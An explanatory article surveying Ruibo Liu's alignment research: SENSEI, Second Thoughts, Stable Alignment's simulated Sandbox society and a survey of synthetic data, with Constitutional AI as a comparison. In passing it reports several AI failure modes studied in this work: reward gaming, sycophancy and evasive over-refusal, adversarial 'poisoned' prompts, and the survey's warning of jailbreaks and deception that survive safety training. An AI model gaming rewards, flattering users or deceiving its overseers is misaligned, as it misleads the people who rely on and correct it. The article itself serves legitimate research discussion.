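# Ruibo Liu's case for synthetic and simulated feedback in AI alignment

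## What problem did Ruibo Liu set out to solve, and how did his first methods work?

Ruibo Liu is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values and intentions. Between 2022 and 2024, he and his co-authors wrote a series of papers about where the training signal for alignment should come from. Developers had mostly collected it from people, who wrote example answers or judged a system's answers. Liu and his co-authors came to argue that models and simulated agents could generate much of this feedback instead. Their first two methods, SENSEI and Second Thoughts, both from 2022, only partly adopt this approach.

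Liu did his doctorate at Dartmouth College, where his lab, the Minds, Machines, and Society Group, announced his thesis defence in February 2024. He had been an intern at Google Brain from 2022, and his undated homepage lists work on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma, all Google language models. The phrase "Moonshot AI research" on his Google Research profile describes a kind of work and is not evidence that he worked at the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

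### Why imitation falls short, and what human feedback costs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, and this training gives kind and cruel sentences equal weight. The simplest correction is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on examples of the answers it should give.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues doubted that training language models further on text prediction would be enough to align them with human values. In *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values* (2022), they fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on alignment data and then asked it which London station one would use, in real life, to get to Hogwarts. They compared the model's loss on two replies, where a lower loss means the model rates the text as more probable. "King's Cross Station" had a loss of 0.105 and the reply that Hogwarts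 is fictional had a loss of 0.204, so picking the more probable reply gives the wrong answer.

Their explanation turns on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, whose value depends on the order in which the two are compared. Here p_World is the distribution of text in the training data, p_LM is the distribution of text the model produces, and p_Human is the distribution of text that people would endorse. Ordinary training minimises KL(p_World ‖ p_LM), which is large when the data contain text to which the model assigns a low probability, so the model has to spread its probability over everything it has seen. Alignment calls for a small KL(p_LM ‖ p_Human), which is large when the model writes text that people would not endorse. A model can cover its data very well and still produce a lot of text that nobody would endorse.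 The divergence from p_Human can't be minimised directly, because nobody has a formula for p_Human.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way round this. People score or compare a model's answers. Developers fit a reward model to those judgements, that is, a separate model that predicts how people would score an answer. They then train the language model, by trial and error, to write answers that get a high predicted score. In its common form the training maximises

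E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before. The number β sets the price of moving away from that copy.

The penalty is there because r is only an estimate. If the raters tended to prefer long answers, the reward model would learn that tendency, and the language model could raise its score by padding its answers. This is reward gaming, in which a model scores well on the training measure without doing what the designers wanted to measure.

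The human part of RLHF is expensive, perhaps more because it keeps requiring new judgements than because each one costs much. To evaluate SENSEI, Liu and colleagues paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk one dollar for 16 questions. At that rate, one answer about each item in a dataset of 20,000 would cost only $1,250 before fees. But RLHF-type methods need people to come back periodically as the model changes, and a new value needs a new round of labels. Detailed ratings and written corrections also take far longer than a click. Liu and colleagues therefore wanted an "offline" method that could learn from labels people had already supplied.

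### SENSEI: spreading one score over a whole answer

SENSEI starts from datasets that pair a situation with a good response and a bad one. The main example is Moral Stories, a set of short everyday situations with a moral and an immoral action for each. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 samples, half good (labelled 1) and half bad (labelled 0), and trained a classifier f to tell them apart. For a new answer y in situation x, the reward is r = σ(log f(x, y)), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward rises as the classifier rates the answer more likely to be good, so the classifier does the job of the reward model in RLHF.

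A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but this score arrives only when the answer is complete. In one Moral Stories item, Miles needs help getting to the airport in a wheelchair and calls his friend Amy. Amy agrees to take him in the good continuation and stays at home to watch television in the bad one. A single score for the whole sentence doesn't show which word made it bad.

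SENSEI handles this with a "critic", a small extra layer on top of GPT-2 that outputs a number V at every step. Training pushes V towards the final reward minus a penalty, so V becomes a running estimate of how well the answer will turn out. In the airport story, a well-trained critic should give a middling estimate after "Amy" and a much lower one after "Amy doesn't".

The "actor" is the part that writes, and it shares the underlying GPT-2. For each token, SENSEI adds up the rewards and critic estimates for the steps that follow, multiplying by 0.95 for each step ahead. An estimate ten steps ahead therefore counts for about 60 per cent of its value. Training then makes tokens with high totals more likely. A further term rewards some randomness in word choice, which keeps the actor from settling too early on one phrasing.

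The penalty in the critic's target is the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen reference copy of GPT-2. An answer that earns a high classifier score by drifting into strange text therefore loses some of its reward. RLHF uses the same defence against reward gaming, and it has the same weakness. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference copy but does not correct the classifier's errors.

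Liu and colleagues compared SENSEI with several other methods on three datasets. They measured "alignment accuracy", the percentage of answers that a classifier put in the good class. They also had 210 people in the United States, spread across the three tasks, rate out of 7 how much they agreed that the text matched the value in question. The results below are for the methods measured both ways, with classifier accuracy followed by the mean human rating.

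| Method | Moral Stories | ETHICS: Deontology | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on all the data | 55.8 / 4.77 | 69.8 / 4.57 | 70.3 / 5.23 |
| Training on the good examples only | 60.4 / 5.22 | 70.4 / 4.85 | 79.2 / 5.25 |
| Writing several answers and reranking them (DialoGPT) | 75.3 / 4.81 | 85.3 / 4.73 | 82.2 / 5.45 |
| SENSEI | 93.5 / 5.25 | 93.1 / 4.91 | 90.3 / 5.61 |

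On Moral Stories, SENSEI beat simple training on the good examples by 33 points of classifier accuracy, but human raters scored the two methods' texts 0.03 apart on a seven-point scale.

The classifier that judged the answers had also supplied the reward, so Liu and colleagues had trained SENSEI to raise the same score they then reported. None of its rivals had that advantage. The classifier was good at its original task, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 95.3 on Moral Stories, but that result on the dataset's own texts gives little assurance about texts that another model has optimised to score well. The classifier also disagreed with people about the reranking method, scoring it 15 points above training on good examples, while people rated it 0.41 below.

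This is not enough to prove reward gaming. The percentage of answers that pass a threshold and an average rating on a seven-point scale need not move together. Liu and colleagues also tested each method's human rating for significance only against plain training, where SENSEI's gain was significant on all three datasets, and never tested SENSEI directly against training on the good examples. On the toxicity data, people and the classifier ranked all four methods in the same order, and SENSEI's lead over training on good examples was larger, at 0.36. Given the Moral Stories figures, though, the 33 points cannot count as independent evidence of better behaviour. A second classifier that had played no part in training would have been an easy and useful check.

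Without the critic's training, accuracy on Moral Stories, as measured by the classifier, fell from 93.5 to 87.4. Readability ratings were slightly lower than with plain training (5.42 versus 5.64), but the difference was not significant. Liu and colleagues also acknowledged that SENSEI can copy outdated or unrepresentative norms from its examples and cannot detect them.

### Second Thoughts: learning to edit a bad answer into a good one

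The next method addressed a different failure. A model that has learned to write good answers from a clean start can still go wrong when its context already contains bad text, whether a hostile user or the model itself wrote it. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) called this a "poisoned" context and trained a model to recover from it. They put the bad answer in the input and taught the model to write a series of edits followed by the repaired answer.

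Nobody had to write those edits by hand, because an algorithm can infer them from a bad answer and a good one. It uses edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one text into another by inserting, deleting and replacing single tokens. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i words of the bad answer into the first j words of the good one. The algorithm takes the cheapest of these options:

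- D(i−1, j) plus the cost of a deletion
- D(i, j−1) plus the cost of an insertion
- D(i−1, j−1) plus the cost of a replacement, or plus nothing if the two words already match

It fills in the values starting with the shortest fragments, then works back from the end to find the route with the lowest total, called the "chain of edits".

For example, the bad answer "I will ignore my friend" and the good answer "I will help my friend" differ by one word. With insertion, deletion and replacement costs of (1, 1, 1), replacing "ignore" with "help" costs 1, while deleting one word and inserting the other costs 2, so the algorithm picks the replacement. With costs of (1, 1, 2), both routes cost 2, and either is a valid chain.

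Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm under five cost settings: (1,1,1), (1,1,2), (1,2,1), (2,1,1) and (1,2,3). For a one-word change like the one above, deletion plus insertion never has a lower total cost than replacing the word, so the variety comes only from ties. In longer rewrites, different settings can keep and overwrite different words, so one human-written pair can give several training examples. The best results came from augmenting the data by a factor of two or three, depending on the later training, and more did not always help.

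A separate module turned the edits into plain English, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the sequence of situation, bad answer, edits and good answer. When the trained model is used, it has no good answer to work from and no algorithm to help it, so it has to generate both the edits and the repaired answer.

This training alone produced many answers that were harmless but irrelevant. In one case, Jerry calls his new friends pigs because they eat lunch together, and the model's repaired version has Jerry telling them that his favourite ice cream is chocolate. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning aimed mainly at relevance. As counterexamples, they paired situations with good answers to other situations, so the text was morally fine but off topic. They tried two ways of using these counterexamples.

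In adversarial imitation learning, they trained an adversary model on only the off-topic examples, then trained the main model to avoid what the adversary would write. For each token a with the preceding text s, the objective rewards −log π_adv(a | s), which is high when the adversary gives the token a low probability. It balances this reward against a term that keeps the main model's own choices likely and a KL penalty for moving too far from the starting point.

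The other refinement, value modelling, is close to SENSEI. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to separate on-topic chains from off-topic ones, and used its score as the reward, with a bonus for variety. SENSEI's classifier instead separated moral answers from immoral ones.

The evaluation clearly improved on SENSEI's. Liu and colleagues wrote that "humans should be the only qualified judges for the value alignment task" and made human ratings their main result. They recruited 297 raters, 99 for each of three datasets, who did not know which method had produced which text. The raters scored how much each edit improved the original answer's alignment with human values, on a scale from 1 to 7.

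Second Thoughts ran on a GPT-2 model of about 340 million parameters. With value modelling, it scored 4.85 on Moral Stories. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF, scored 4.20, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and no RLHF, scored 3.28. Second Thoughts had a wider lead over InstructGPT on the other two datasets. It scored 5.48 against 3.92 on MIC, a collection of chatbot replies graded against moral rules of thumb, and 5.57 against 3.06 on the deontology part of ETHICS, which covers excuses for refusing everyday requests.

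These ratings had no part in the training, so they are much better evidence than SENSEI's classifier accuracy. They don't show that Second Thoughts is better than RLHF, though, because Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned it on each dataset, while InstructGPT got only a one-line instruction to make the sentence align with morality. They kept the prompts simple on purpose, reasoning that most users would do the same. That is a fair test of convenience, but it favors Second Thoughts over a general-purpose model. The edits alone were also not enough on Moral Stories, where the version without reinforcement learning scored 3.80, below InstructGPT.

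The tests on unfamiliar data show more directly whether the edits teach anything general. Liu and colleagues trained on each main dataset and tested on two small ones, TruthfulQA (299 questions that tempt a model into common falsehoods) and HHH (178 items on being helpful, honest and harmless). On TruthfulQA, models trained on Moral Stories or MIC passed InstructGPT after about a quarter of one pass through the training data. Results on HHH were similar, except that training on ETHICS helped little. When Liu and colleagues removed the chains of edits and trained straight from bad answer to good, performance fell substantially, especially early in training. Because this comparison kept the human data fixed and removed only the machine-made part, it is the best evidence in either paper that machine-made training material helped.

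Because the edits were visible, a person could also change one and let the model finish. One question asked for something within five feet that could put out a fire. The bad answer was to use a hand, and the model changed it to running and calling for help, which raters found poorly connected to the question (2.51 out of 7 for coherence). When a person changed the edit to "will take something like sand", the model added "to avoid injuring myself", and coherence rose to 4.78. On a set of Moral Stories errors corrected this way, Second Thoughts was rated 5.28 for alignment, compared with 4.56 for InstructGPT after people had rewritten its prompts.

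Liu and colleagues also examined how ratings varied with the raters' politics. On a seven-point scale from Democrat to Republican, each step towards Republican was associated with a rating 0.16 lower for the value-modelling version. The difference between the two ends of the scale is almost a full point, more than the gap between Second Thoughts and InstructGPT on Moral Stories. This does not overturn the ranking, since the same pool of people rated every method, but it does mean that an average "alignment" score depends on who is recruited. They also noted that human values may change over time, in which case the method would need retraining on new human demonstrations.

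Neither of the 2022 methods required anyone to label new training data, and both generated a good deal of training signal automatically. In SENSEI, a classifier scored each new answer. In Second Thoughts, an algorithm wrote the chains of edits, and mismatched pairs supplied the off-topic examples. But the judgement of which answer was good almost always came from an existing dataset that people had labelled. The exception was RealToxicityPrompts, one of SENSEI's three datasets, in which GPT-2 had written the continuations and Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, had labelled them. Otherwise, the methods could learn a value that had no labelled examples only by transfer from another value. Liu and his co-authors did not use simulated agents to write and rate answers until 2023.

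## How does Stable Alignment learn from simulated conversations, and how well did it do?

Stable Alignment trains a language model on recorded conversations among simulated agents. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argued that people learn norms by doing or saying something, seeing how others react, and adjusting, while language models learn from a fixed body of text and never get a reaction. Liu and colleagues blamed this "social isolation" for models that handle unfamiliar situations badly, give in to manipulative prompts and repeat stock refusals.

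The analogy is looser than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately kept the model they trained out of the simulation to avoid the "model collapse" that can follow when a model learns from its own output. It was trained on transcripts of conversations among other models, which are also a fixed body of text. But unlike ordinary training examples, the transcripts include several answers to one question, a score for each and written reasons for the scores. The experiments can test whether a model learns more from this material than from good answers alone.

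### One question in Sandbox

The simulated society, Sandbox, is a 10×10 grid with one agent in each cell. Each agent is a language model with a memory of the questions it has answered. Liu and colleagues give one example question, which asks how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught.

The agent that receives the question first searches its memory for a similar one. If it finds a close enough match, its old answer goes into the prompt. An agent that had once refused to help with shoplifting would see that refusal before drafting its answer about the cash register, which pushes it to answer consistently.

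Sandbox then sends the question and the draft to a random subset of the other agents within range. These peers rate the draft from 1 to 7 for alignment with shared social values and explain the rating. They also rate engagement, meaning how much they would like to go on talking to the draft's author. The first agent uses this feedback to revise its answer and stores the new version in memory, where it will constrain later answers. Liu and colleagues call this procedure Back-Scatter.

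Separate observer agents, which have no memory, rate the answer before and after the revision, and their ratings go into the training data. The simulation stops when the product of the alignment and engagement ratings no longer improves.

Liu and colleagues describe the stored answer as a group consensus and write of encouraging social norms to emerge, but their prompts largely set those norms in advance. The prompt for peers defines an aligned answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, and briefly explains each term. The agents are applying a rubric that the researchers wrote, and the instructions for the human evaluators contain the same rubric almost word for word. This is a reasonable way to build a training set, but it tells us little about whether agents can work out norms together.

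For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues built three societies of 100 agents, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The observers ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The agents discussed questions from a pool of 9,662, all taken from a human-feedback dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Their conversations yielded 169,000 training samples.

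### From conversations to a trained model

Liu and colleagues sorted the records into three kinds of data, one for each stage of training:

- **Imitation.** The model sees several answers to the same question and learns to favour the one with the highest rating.
- **Self-critique.** The model sees a question with an answer, good or bad, and learns to write the feedback. This stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
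- **Realignment.** The prompt contains a question with a bad answer already attached, and the model learns to write feedback and a better answer. The idea comes from Second Thoughts, but simulated agents now write both the bad answer and the repair.

Imitation and realignment use a loss that Liu and colleagues call Contrastive Preference Optimization:

J = J_best + λ · Σ max(J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) · M, 0)

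J_best is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the highest-rated answer, and it falls as the model assigns that answer a higher probability. J_i is the same loss for one of the worse answers, and the sum runs over all of them. r_best and r_i are the ratings of these answers. M is a constant that converts a difference in rating into a required difference in loss, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

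Suppose a good answer has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.2, and a bad answer has a rating of 3 and a loss of 2.0. Let M be 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, and λ be 0.2. The ratings differ by 4, so the bad answer's loss should be at least 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 higher than the good one's. It is only 0.8 higher, so the penalty is 1.2 − 2.0 + 2.0 = 1.2. The total loss is the good answer's loss plus λ times the penalty, or 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

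If the good answer's loss stays the same, the penalty disappears once the bad answer's loss reaches 3.2, which makes the gap between them 2.0. With losses averaged over tokens, that gap means the model gives a typical token of the bad answer about a seventh of the probability it gives one in the good answer. An answer rated 6 would need a gap of only 0.5. It would already have that at a loss of 2.0, so there would be no penalty.

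Without the floor at zero, the model could keep lowering its total loss by making bad answers less and less probable, long after it had learned to avoid them. When Liu and colleagues penalized bad answers more heavily, by raising λ or putting more of them in each batch, alignment ratings fell and the text became less natural by an automatic measure. They settled on λ = 0.2 and three worse answers for each good one.

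The paper's pseudo-code differs slightly from its formula. The formula applies the floor to each bad answer and then adds the results, while the pseudo-code averages first and then applies the floor. Suppose the example above had a second bad answer, with a rating of 5 and a loss of 4.0. Its term is 1.2 − 4.0 + 1.0 = −1.8. The formula counts this as zero and keeps the first answer's penalty of 1.2. The pseudo-code averages the two terms to −0.3, so the floor removes the penalty even though the first bad answer is still too probable. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between the two.

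The ratings are fixed before training starts, so Stable Alignment, unlike RLHF, needs no reward model in memory during training, and the agents can hold their conversations in parallel beforehand. Training took about ten hours on eight A100 GPUs.

### What the experiments found

The model being trained was Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The main test, HH, has 200 questions from the same Anthropic collection as the Sandbox questions, with no overlap. The adversarial version, HH-A, adds a bad answer to the end of each question. Human raters scored the replies on both tests from 1 to 10. The other columns below give the share of items on which the model chose the right answer.

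| Method | HH | HH-A | Moral Stories | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| TRLX (open-source RLHF) | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critique | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
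| Stable Alignment, all stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and RRHF learns from rankings. Stable Alignment beat both on every test and came close to the 2023 version of ChatGPT, a much stronger system than the 7-billion-parameter base model used for Stable Alignment. These comparisons are historical and don't show how present-day methods rank.

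Liu and colleagues made the Sandbox data available to all the rival training methods. This makes the comparison a fairer test of training recipes, because no rival lost because it lacked the data. It also means we can't tell from the table whether simulated feedback is better or worse than human feedback. Testing that would require running the same recipe on human ratings and human-written revisions.

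In the middle rows, the new loss with imitation alone did about as well as RRHF (6.43 against 6.40 on HH, and 6.27 against 6.24 on HH-A). Most of the lead appeared with the realignment stage. Without it, the adversarial score was 6.59 instead of 8.23. The transcripts of criticism and revision seem to have contributed more than the loss did, which supports Liu and colleagues' description of their method as "data-centric".

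Stable Alignment trained the model on the same format that the adversarial test, HH-A, uses. Each HH-A item is a question with a bad answer attached, and a realignment sample adds a good answer after the bad one. The model learned to resist this attack very well, but its high HH-A score is poor evidence of how well it resists the many other kinds of manipulation.

It is also odd that the "attack" raised some models' scores. Stable Alignment and ChatGPT both did better on HH-A than on HH. Unicorn, a version of Google's PaLM 2, scored 7.33 on HH and 8.31 on HH-A before any Stable Alignment training. Perhaps a bad answer in the prompt helps a model that is already well aligned by showing it what to avoid. The same text lowered the scores of weaker models like Alpaca by about three points.

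In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge instead of human raters. Stable Alignment also scored highest there among the methods other than ChatGPT, with 7.17 on the ordinary questions and 8.23 on the adversarial ones. Switching to human raters was still worthwhile, because *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), which trained agents on simulated social interactions filtered by a model's ratings, found that model judges overestimate agents trained this way.

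In direct comparisons, people judged Stable Alignment at least as good as ChatGPT 66 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 69 per cent on adversarial ones. In a separate study, 206 people in the United States rated answers on a seven-point scale. Stable Alignment scored 5.52 for harmlessness and ChatGPT 5.69, but the difference was not significant. The version fine-tuned only on good answers scored 4.25. The raters also found Stable Alignment significantly more engaging than ChatGPT, at 4.68 against 4.15.

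Stable Alignment helped less when the starting model was already good. On HH, it raised Bison, the smaller of the two PaLM 2 models that Liu and colleagues tried, from 6.21 to 7.49, but Unicorn only from 7.33 to 7.55. The training did not hurt general knowledge, as Alpaca's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rose from 33.7 to 34.2.

### Does the society matter?

None of these results shows that a hundred agents are better than one. In a more direct test, described in an appendix to the published paper, Liu and colleagues generated the training data from a simulation with a single agent.

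On HH, the model trained on this data scored 7.22, compared with 7.35 for the full society. Alpaca started at 5.49, so data from one agent produced about 93 per cent of the full society's gain. With LLaMA-2 as the base, the share was about 91 per cent. The 0.13-point difference on HH is small on a ten-point scale, and Liu and colleagues reported no significance test for it.

The result was very different on the toxicity test, which used RealToxicityPrompts and an automated scorer, with higher scores being better. Alpaca scored 10.6, the single-agent version 11.5 and the full version 13.7, so the single-agent version achieved only about 29 per cent of the full version's gain over Alpaca. With LLaMA-2 it achieved about 39 per cent. The society therefore accounted for most of the improvement on toxic prompts, though it added little on ordinary questions.

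Liu and colleagues attributed the drop to the fact that a lone agent has no chance to improve during the simulation, so its data can be no better than its starting level. If they are right, feedback and revision matter, and the number of agents may be incidental. The experiment removed the other agents and the feedback and revision at the same time, so a useful further comparison would have been a single model that criticised and revised its own drafts, with the same amount of data.

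There is some reason to think such a model would do well, because "peer" feedback in Sandbox was already rather close to a model criticising itself. The agents within a society shared one underlying model, and the drafting prompt distinguished them only by a number and their past answers.

Later researchers have often not used a large simulated society. Pang, Tang and colleagues, in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, had one model play all the parts in a scene built around a user's request, so that it could consider the social consequences before answering. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) also trains a model on simulated social dialogues, 16 at a time, but the feedback comes from one larger model, prompted to act as two different specialists. The student model has 4 billion parameters and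 the teacher has 27 billion. Unlike Stable Alignment's model, this student takes part in the conversations it learns from, which is closer to the original argument about learning through interaction.

### Where the human labels went

Nobody had to label the 169,000 samples by hand, but human judgement entered the process earlier. The questions came from a dataset built to collect human feedback. More importantly, people's ratings had already shaped the models that played the agents and observers.

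OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that its training aligns the InstructGPT models with the preferences of its labelers and of the researchers who instructed them, but that this doesn't guarantee alignment with any broader group. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI used full RLHF for text-davinci-003. Scale, a data-labelling company, helped supply the feedback.

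The observers had a similar history. OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT by having people write both sides of conversations and rank alternative replies. It acknowledged that these trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and that this had helped make the model wordy. If gpt-3.5-turbo has the same preference when it rates other models' answers, the trainers' preference will have affected the Sandbox ratings without any new human labels.

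One of the published samples may show this kind of inheritance. Liu and colleagues criticised models that recite "I'm an AI language model" and noted that theirs rarely opens an answer that way. Yet when they asked it for the next step in a bank robbery, its refusal included the words "As an AI language model, my purpose is to assist". OpenAI listed this sort of phrase among those ChatGPT overused. The agents are the most likely source of the wording, although one sample isn't enough to be sure.

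Liu and colleagues partly answered the worry that their method merely copies RLHF models by running the simulation using only agents that had not been trained against a reward model, such as text-davinci-002. The HH score was 7.31, almost the same as the usual 7.35, and the adversarial score did not fall. The method evidently doesn't need RLHF-trained agents in the society.

Text-davinci-002 still depended on human labels. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, drawing on OpenAI's documentation, explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. One commenter quoted Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, as saying that those outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". Some of these may have been RLHF models, so a reward model could have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly.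 The change also affected only the social agents. If gpt-3.5-turbo remained the observer, a model trained with RLHF still supplied the ratings.

Developers do save by reusing one company's labelling effort across many simulated conversations and new models. But they also reuse the judgement of the people OpenAI hired, and a simulation has no obvious way to correct that judgement where it was mistaken or too narrow. For this reason, some researchers have gone back to asking people directly. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argued in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* that existing simulated agents are not grounded in human preferences about intermediate decisions such as planning, recalling and reflecting. They built an interface to collect human judgements of those steps.

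## What does Liu claim for synthetic data in alignment, and what does he concede?

In April 2024, Liu and ten co-authors from Google DeepMind, Stanford and Georgia Tech made a broader case for synthetic data than any of the method papers had. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) surveys the uses of data produced by algorithms, models or simulations rather than by people. Most of the survey covers fields other than alignment, such as mathematics, programming and translation. The short part on alignment recommends generated data but also gives several reasons to distrust it.

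### Why generate the data?

Liu's argument begins with the problems of human annotation. It can be "prohibitively expensive at scale", and its quality is uneven because annotators write in different styles and some do poor work. Generated data is cheap, and researchers can decide which ethical dilemmas, social situations and cultural norms it covers and produce as many examples of each as they need.

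With synthetic data, control may matter more than price. One of the survey's examples is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. More human feedback of the usual kind may not cure this and can make it worse, because people sometimes prefer the sycophantic answer, and reward models fitted to their judgements sometimes score it higher. Jerry Wei, who co-wrote the survey, and colleagues had earlier generated examples that teach a model not to be swayed by the user's opinion. Training on them reduced sycophancy on prompts the model had not seen.

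Liu and colleagues also wrote that as models approach or pass human level, they will need "better-than-average-human quality data to progress". Cao, Lu and colleagues made a similar argument in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (June 2024). They argued that once a model writes better answers than an ordinary annotator, useful examples have to come from more expensive experts, and people become worse at judging which of two answers is better.

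This is convincing for a proof or a computer program, where "better" has a fairly clear meaning, but the word's meaning is less clear for values. A model may apply a rule more consistently than a tired rater, or notice a danger the rater missed. But when people disagree about what is right, as the raters of Second Thoughts did along political lines, a label doesn't become more accurate because a more capable model wrote it. Average opinion is also part of what an aligned model is supposed to learn about.

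Liu and colleagues hoped that synthetic data would help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Existing methods simulate a debate, a reflection or a series of revisions, and their survey puts Stable Alignment in the last group. They proposed research into methods that could cover more situations and target particular weaknesses with less data, but they had no experiments to support the proposal. The survey has more concrete evidence about safety testing. In one project, models wrote 154 sets of questions for testing other models, and people verified them.

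### Constitutional AI

The survey's main example of generated alignment data is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a method for training a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers instead wrote principles and had a model apply them in two stages.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers then instruct it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it responds that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. When told to rewrite the answer, it advises against hacking the wifi. The researchers run this procedure four times for each request, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. They then use the revised answers as examples for supervised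 fine-tuning.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. The researchers give these to a separate feedback model as options A and B, along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The label is the probability the feedback model assigns to each option, scaled so that the two add up to 1. If it assigns 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, the label for A is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. The researchers fit a reward model to these labels, then use it to train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

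Crowdworkers who talked with the finished models judged the new assistant more harmless than an older one trained on human labels of harm. The new assistant was also almost never evasive, whereas the older one often refused to discuss sensitive subjects.

The comparison was not quite even. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. The human labels behind the older assistant were collected without this instruction and had probably rewarded dodging. Some of the new method's lead may therefore come from clearer aims rather than better judgement by the feedback model. This also shows why developers like the method, because Anthropic could change its aims by rewriting a few sentences, while the old labels still reflected the old instructions.

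Constitutional AI removed human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, so the survey overstates the change when it describes the method as replacing the real human data in the RLHF process. The feedback model supplied 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, but Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, over 40 per cent of the total. People had also written 42,496 of the requests designed to provoke harmful answers.

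Bai and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions generally helped. With too much training, the assistant began adding stock reassurances that people were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers had chosen the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. They also said that for AI to supervise AI, the supervisor has to keep pace with the abilities of the system it supervises and stay aligned itself. Liu and colleagues' hope for scalable oversight depends on the same conditions.

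### What the survey concedes

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that "low-fidelity" preference data (generated judgements that only roughly resemble human ones) may miss the nuances of what people think. They added that models trained on such data may be easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their training) and may behave deceptively in ways that survive safety training. These are serious admissions from the lead author of Stable Alignment, because much of its success came from resisting one kind of adversarial prompt.

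They also warned that synthetic data can introduce "ambiguity" about what a model is aligned to, and their example was Constitutional AI, which they had also presented as the main success. With human labels, a developer can at least find out who the raters were and what instructions they had. A generated label depends on a written principle, how the feedback model applies it, and whatever shaped that model earlier. If the assistant later behaves oddly, it is hard to tell which of these caused it.

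Bai and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, arguing that a short list of principles is easy for anyone to read, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarise what a model learns from them. This is an advantage because people can argue about the list. Still, a principle against "harmful" answers doesn't settle whether a blunt answer about drug doses is harmful, and the feedback model decides thousands of such cases. The list therefore makes it easier to inspect what the developer intended than what values the model ends up with.

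Liu also concedes that synthetic data may contain reworded benchmark questions, because benchmarks often come from public text. For example, a generated story in which Priya refuses to drive her injured neighbour to hospital could teach another model the answer to the Moral Stories item about Amy and Miles without sharing a phrase with it. The usual checks for leaked test questions rely on individual tokens, so they would miss this. Liu and colleagues recommended that developers keep their own protected benchmarks. This would help the developers, but outsiders can't easily verify a score on a secret test.

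They suggested addressing the problems with the data itself by combining it with real data, generating more complex and varied scenarios, and building interactive simulations that "can be synced with the real world". They did not test these remedies or say how much real data would be enough. More variety helps only if the generated judgements are sound, since a model that misjudges one kind of dilemma will probably misjudge other versions of it. Real data and simulations synced with the real world are more promising because they can reveal the mistake.

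### What can check the data?

How much that matters depends on the field. Programmers can check generated code by running it. AlphaGeometry, a system the survey discusses, learned from 100 million synthetic examples, and a symbolic deduction engine verifies the steps it proposes in a geometry proof.

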